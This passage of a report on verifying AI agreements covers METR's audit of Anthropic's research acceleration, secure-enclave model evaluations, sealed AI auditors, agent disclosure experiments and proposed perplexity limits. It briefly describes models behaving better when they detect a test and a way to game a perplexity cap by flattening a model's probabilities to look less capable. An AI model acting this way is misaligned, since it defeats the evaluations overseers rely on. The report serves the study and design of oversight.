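Cankaya's design offers some protection against this last danger, because the verifier keeps only hashes and the owner keeps the traffic. But it also lets the verifier run new software on old records. An owner worried about future analysis would fear this, though it helps catch violations that earlier tests missed. Cankaya suggests that the sealed room run only programs both sides have signed. The owner could then refuse a new test, but the verifier might take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

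Daley's main remedy is filterability, the ability to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley also wants the parties to test how much information leaks when a verifier repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. These measures would apply only to the agreed channels, since no treaty can limit what a state infers from its own satellites and spies.

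Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but doesn't name them. Daley thinks the work demonstrates a useful method but doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Results for separate tasks can't show this, because a state could combine the answers from all six.

The cycle is an argument by analogy with arms control, since there is no treaty on AI compute in which to observe it. It could end if the owner can confirm that a channel carries only one agreed bit, because better analysis of that channel can't extract more than that bit. Daley acknowledges that no check can create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from leading in AI would have little reason to warn its rivals about large training runs.

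Daley proposes that governments, laboratories and chip makers test candidate systems together before negotiating a treaty, measuring what each one detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban, and its methods later became part of that treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as unofficial exercises.

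## Case reports from audits of AI companies and models

Several AI companies let outsiders examine their models and internal records, although governments do not yet inspect each other's AI laboratories. In the company audits, the auditor is the verifier and the company is the inspected party. Competitors, legislators and the public see only what the auditor publishes, so a company can let the auditor look closely and still limit what everyone else learns.

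### What auditors can examine

| What the auditor gets | What it can help to establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's questions | Whether the model does something forbidden when asked | Little, if the company already sells access to the model |
| Answers from a version without safeguards | What the model could do if someone removed its restrictions | Dangerous abilities that the public version hides |
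| Internal activity, the numbers a model computes while it works | Whether the model recognises that it is being tested | Much of the architecture |
| Weights | What further training could make the model do | The whole model |
| Training records and scores of unreleased models | How fast the company is improving its models, and why | Methods, computing power and plans |
| Staff interviews and records of decisions | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Strategy, and what employees think of it |

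A model's answers alone are weak evidence that it never does something. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen. The model may also behave better when it detects a test.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that how much access auditors get should depend on the scope of the audit and on how certain its readers need to be. They suggest protecting the most sensitive material by showing it only to part of the auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive for any outsider to see.

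### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually deep audit of an AI company. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The work lasted 11 weeks, from August to October. Anthropic provided data on training methods, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

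METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. The types of access in the table are therefore not cumulative. METR saw records that companies rarely show outsiders, but it had to rely on scores supplied by Anthropic for the newest models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. The estimate varied with the method:

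| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| The team's judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

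Readers can see how much the estimate changes with different assumptions, but they can't check the unreleased models' scores, and those scores matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace could explain the scores of the released models alone. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation hard to defend.

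Readers also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from speeding up further, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### More detail for the auditor than for the public

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

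As Brinsa recounts, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which is true of both 1.1 and 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

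An auditor who sees the exact figure can warn readers when a coarse statement is misleading, if the company lets the auditor publish the warning. Deep access can also reveal ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this.

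An auditor can also judge the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts, so METR knew what the public would not see.

Journalists may remove further detail. AP (2026) wrote that the November assessment showed Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the possibility that the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

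### Who else should see the evidence?

A committee of the British Parliament, through its chair, Liam Byrne, requested the unredacted report on 27 November 2026. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

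Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. The objection is fair, since a committee does not build AI models. Anthropic could still worry about a leak, which would be harder to trace the more people read the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full audit reports to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version.

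Anthropic has given a few outsiders more access rather than publishing more. In October 2026 it gave METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators should see it and share their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

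This fits the idea that companies will accept closer inspection if they can limit what is disclosed. But Anthropic had also called for slower AI development and promised stronger outside assessment, so it might have given METR access even without the right to redact. However, Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

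The redactions limit what the public learns, but METR's staff saw the redacted material and will remember it, so Anthropic has to trust them not to misuse it. An American company may trust an American nonprofit this far, but it would hardly trust inspectors from the Chinese government.

### Agreed code on private data

Two organisations can also test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried this in 2024, in the pilot that Harack cites as a model for verification. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

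1. Anthropic put a model on its server and the institute put test questions on its own. Each also supplied an invented substitute in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the substitutes, then submitted the code with rules for how it could use the real material and who would get the results.
3. Both organisations read the code and signed it.
4. The real model and questions travelled in encrypted form to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.
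5. The enclave ran the agreed code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, which erased everything else.

Before sending anything, each side could ask the enclave for an attestation, a statement that identifies the software the enclave is running and is signed with a key inside the hardware. An enclave running different software would produce a different statement.

The pilot tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, on five rows from a public collection of biology questions, so it protected no actual secrets. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot therefore tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but not whether the enclave could withstand an attack.

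The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving the code. Five rows and a short program are easy to review, but an audit with hundreds of tests would need much more of this work.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) says such demonstrations bring routine outside scrutiny within reach. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is more reserved, acknowledging that the 2024 pilot did not achieve its main goal of protecting real confidential material on both sides.

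OpenMined reports a later trial in which the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Google therefore could not train the model on the questions beforehand or learn which topics the evaluators cared about.

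But the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the chips' protection would hold against the company that owned both the model and the machines. They also received only the model's answers, which is the most basic kind of access in the table, though their questions were better protected. Trask and colleagues warn that larger tests bring a new risk, because the timing of messages between many chips could reveal secrets about the model.

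### An AI inspector that gives only a verdict

Agreed code works well when someone can write the test in advance. Other questions require an inspector to read files and decide what matters. Cankaya describes an AI auditor in protected hardware for this job.

The auditor's designers tested it in 2026 on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. They treated the code as private and asked about five general properties, such as whether it implemented the system the paper described. For each question, the auditor explored the files, reasoned about them and returned a yes or no, so the five answers reveal at most five bits about each paper's code.

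Each verdict came with a chain of hashes, signed by the hardware, that tied the auditor's reasoning to the exact files it had examined. The chain can show that nobody swapped the files or altered the record afterwards, but not that the auditor reasoned correctly. The verifier has to trust the auditor's judgement without reading its reasons.

The code was in fact public, so outsiders can check the verdicts against it. This makes the papers a good test of accuracy, but they test security poorly because the researchers had no reason to plant misleading comments or hide forbidden functions among thousands of harmless files, as a company that broke a rule might. Both sides also have to trust the chip, because a flaw in it could let the owner forge a verdict or let the verifier read the files.

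### Do AI agents trust sealed hardware?

Enclaves could also help with business negotiations. An inventor who wants to sell an idea to an investor has to describe it, but the investor may then no longer need to pay. In a design called an NDAI zone, AI agents for the inventor and the investor negotiate inside an enclave, which releases the contract if they agree and deletes everything they discussed if they don't. In theory, the inventor's agent should then disclose the idea in full.

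In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether AI agents become more open under these conditions. They had ten language models play the seller of ten inventions, varied what the models were told about the negotiation's security, and ran each case five times. Another AI model scored how much of the invention each of the 2,000 replies revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

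| What the selling agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave, with no attestation available | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| The prompt claimed an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

The claim alone raised disclosure by 0.142, and an attestation that supported it added only another 0.023 on average. The effect of the attestation varied widely between models. After a successful attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed.

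The agents in this experiment were almost as open when promised secrecy as when given a binding limit, but it would be risky to assume that real inspected parties would behave the same way. The secrets and attestations were fake, and the researchers saved time and money by not running the agents in an enclave. Repeating the test in a real enclave would be difficult, because nobody outside could read the replies to score them. Companies' newer models may also be better at judging evidence such as attestations.

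A related trial used the board game Diplomacy, in which players make secret alliances. Bottazzi and Park expected AI players to form stronger alliances if they could negotiate in an NDAI zone. Instead, the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, apparently because they couldn't use the secure channel effectively.

### Limits on what a proof can hide

Mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust an enclave, but they can't replace an inspector's judgement in every case. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* concerns claims whose verification depends on an oracle, which is an outside source of answers such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. The paper proves that no method can verify every such claim while keeping the underlying secret hidden, even if the verifier has plenty of time.

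The proof uses an imaginary table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as the structure of a molecule, and each of the *m* columns for a test, where zero means a pass. The owner claims to know a row that passes every test. There are 2^*m* rows, each with a probability of 2^−*m* of passing, so the chance that none passes is

(1 − 2^−*m*)^(2^*m*) ≈ 0.37

when *m* is large. Suppose none does. A cheat can still pick a row at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. The verifier receives the same messages that an honest owner of a passing row would have sent. It can expose the cheat only by asking the oracle about that particular row, and to do so it has to know which row it is.

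A verifier who can catch the cheat can therefore sometimes discover an honest owner's secret too. The drug industry has the same problem, because a buyer who wants to test a molecule independently needs a sample, and a sample reveals the structure.

The result also covers debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. If both know the secret, either can reveal it. If only the honest system knows it, the proof still shows that no method can always keep it hidden.

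The oracle could get around this by signing its answers. An expert could examine the secret and sign an opinion, and the owner could then prove that the signed opinion supports the claim without showing the verifier the secret. But the owner has to trust the expert with the secret, and the verifier has to trust the expert to sign only honest opinions. If the oracle is a computer program, sealed hardware could do the signing.

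The theorem does not rule out private proofs of ordinary calculations, such as counting the operations in a committed training record. It matters more for rules that require judgement, such as whether a company took a safety warning seriously. METR's role at Anthropic resembles the signing expert's, because METR's staff saw the evidence and readers rely on their opinion of it.

### The case for deep access

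Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace deep audits, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories under controlled conditions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

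| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies more on information the company provides | Recommended now for all developers of the most advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the organisation | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and checks across more of the company | Not yet feasible |
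| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's assessment had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and access to training data. But Anthropic supplied the scores and could decline individual requests, so deliberate deception by a company would have been hard to detect even in this audit. A treaty between rival states would need something close to AAL-4, since each government would expect the other to try to deceive it.

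A company can also change its models soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they change. For things that change quickly, they recommend continuous automated monitoring, which would give auditors more information and so increase what companies have to protect.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if their proposals created more demand for audits. To address such conflicts of interest, the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that companies be unable to shop around for a favourable auditor, and that an independent body oversee the auditors.

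### A disclosure that is too vague for its purpose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks developers which of three ranges their amount of training text falls into. The middle range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, spans a factor of 10,000.

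For data copied from websites, most companies have to list only the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. A company that collected text from 3 million domains would list 300,000, and a novelist's small website would probably be among the other 2.7 million. If someone had copied one of the novelist's books to a larger site, the list might include that site but not the book.

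Organisations representing European authors, performers and publishers criticised the template and related rules for failing to meaningfully protect their rights. They have a point, because although a range is a sensible way to hide a company's exact recipe, it doesn't show copyright holders whether the company used a particular work.

A private search tool might work better than the public summary. A copyright holder could submit a text, and sealed software could check the training data for it and return a yes or no. The copyright holder would learn more than from the summary, and competitors would learn less. As with other yes-or-no checks, the company would need to limit the number of searches.

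### One number for a model's ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

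Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model gives a probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens, the perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

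A single perplexity figure reveals very little about how a company built its model, though it may show competitors how far ahead the company is. Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence a month earlier, but on 4 December its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on the problem.

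But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, halve all the model's probabilities and spread the remaining probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would roughly double the perplexity without changing which token is most likely. An auditor would notice the trick by examining the model, but not from the final number alone.

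Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable without exceeding it.
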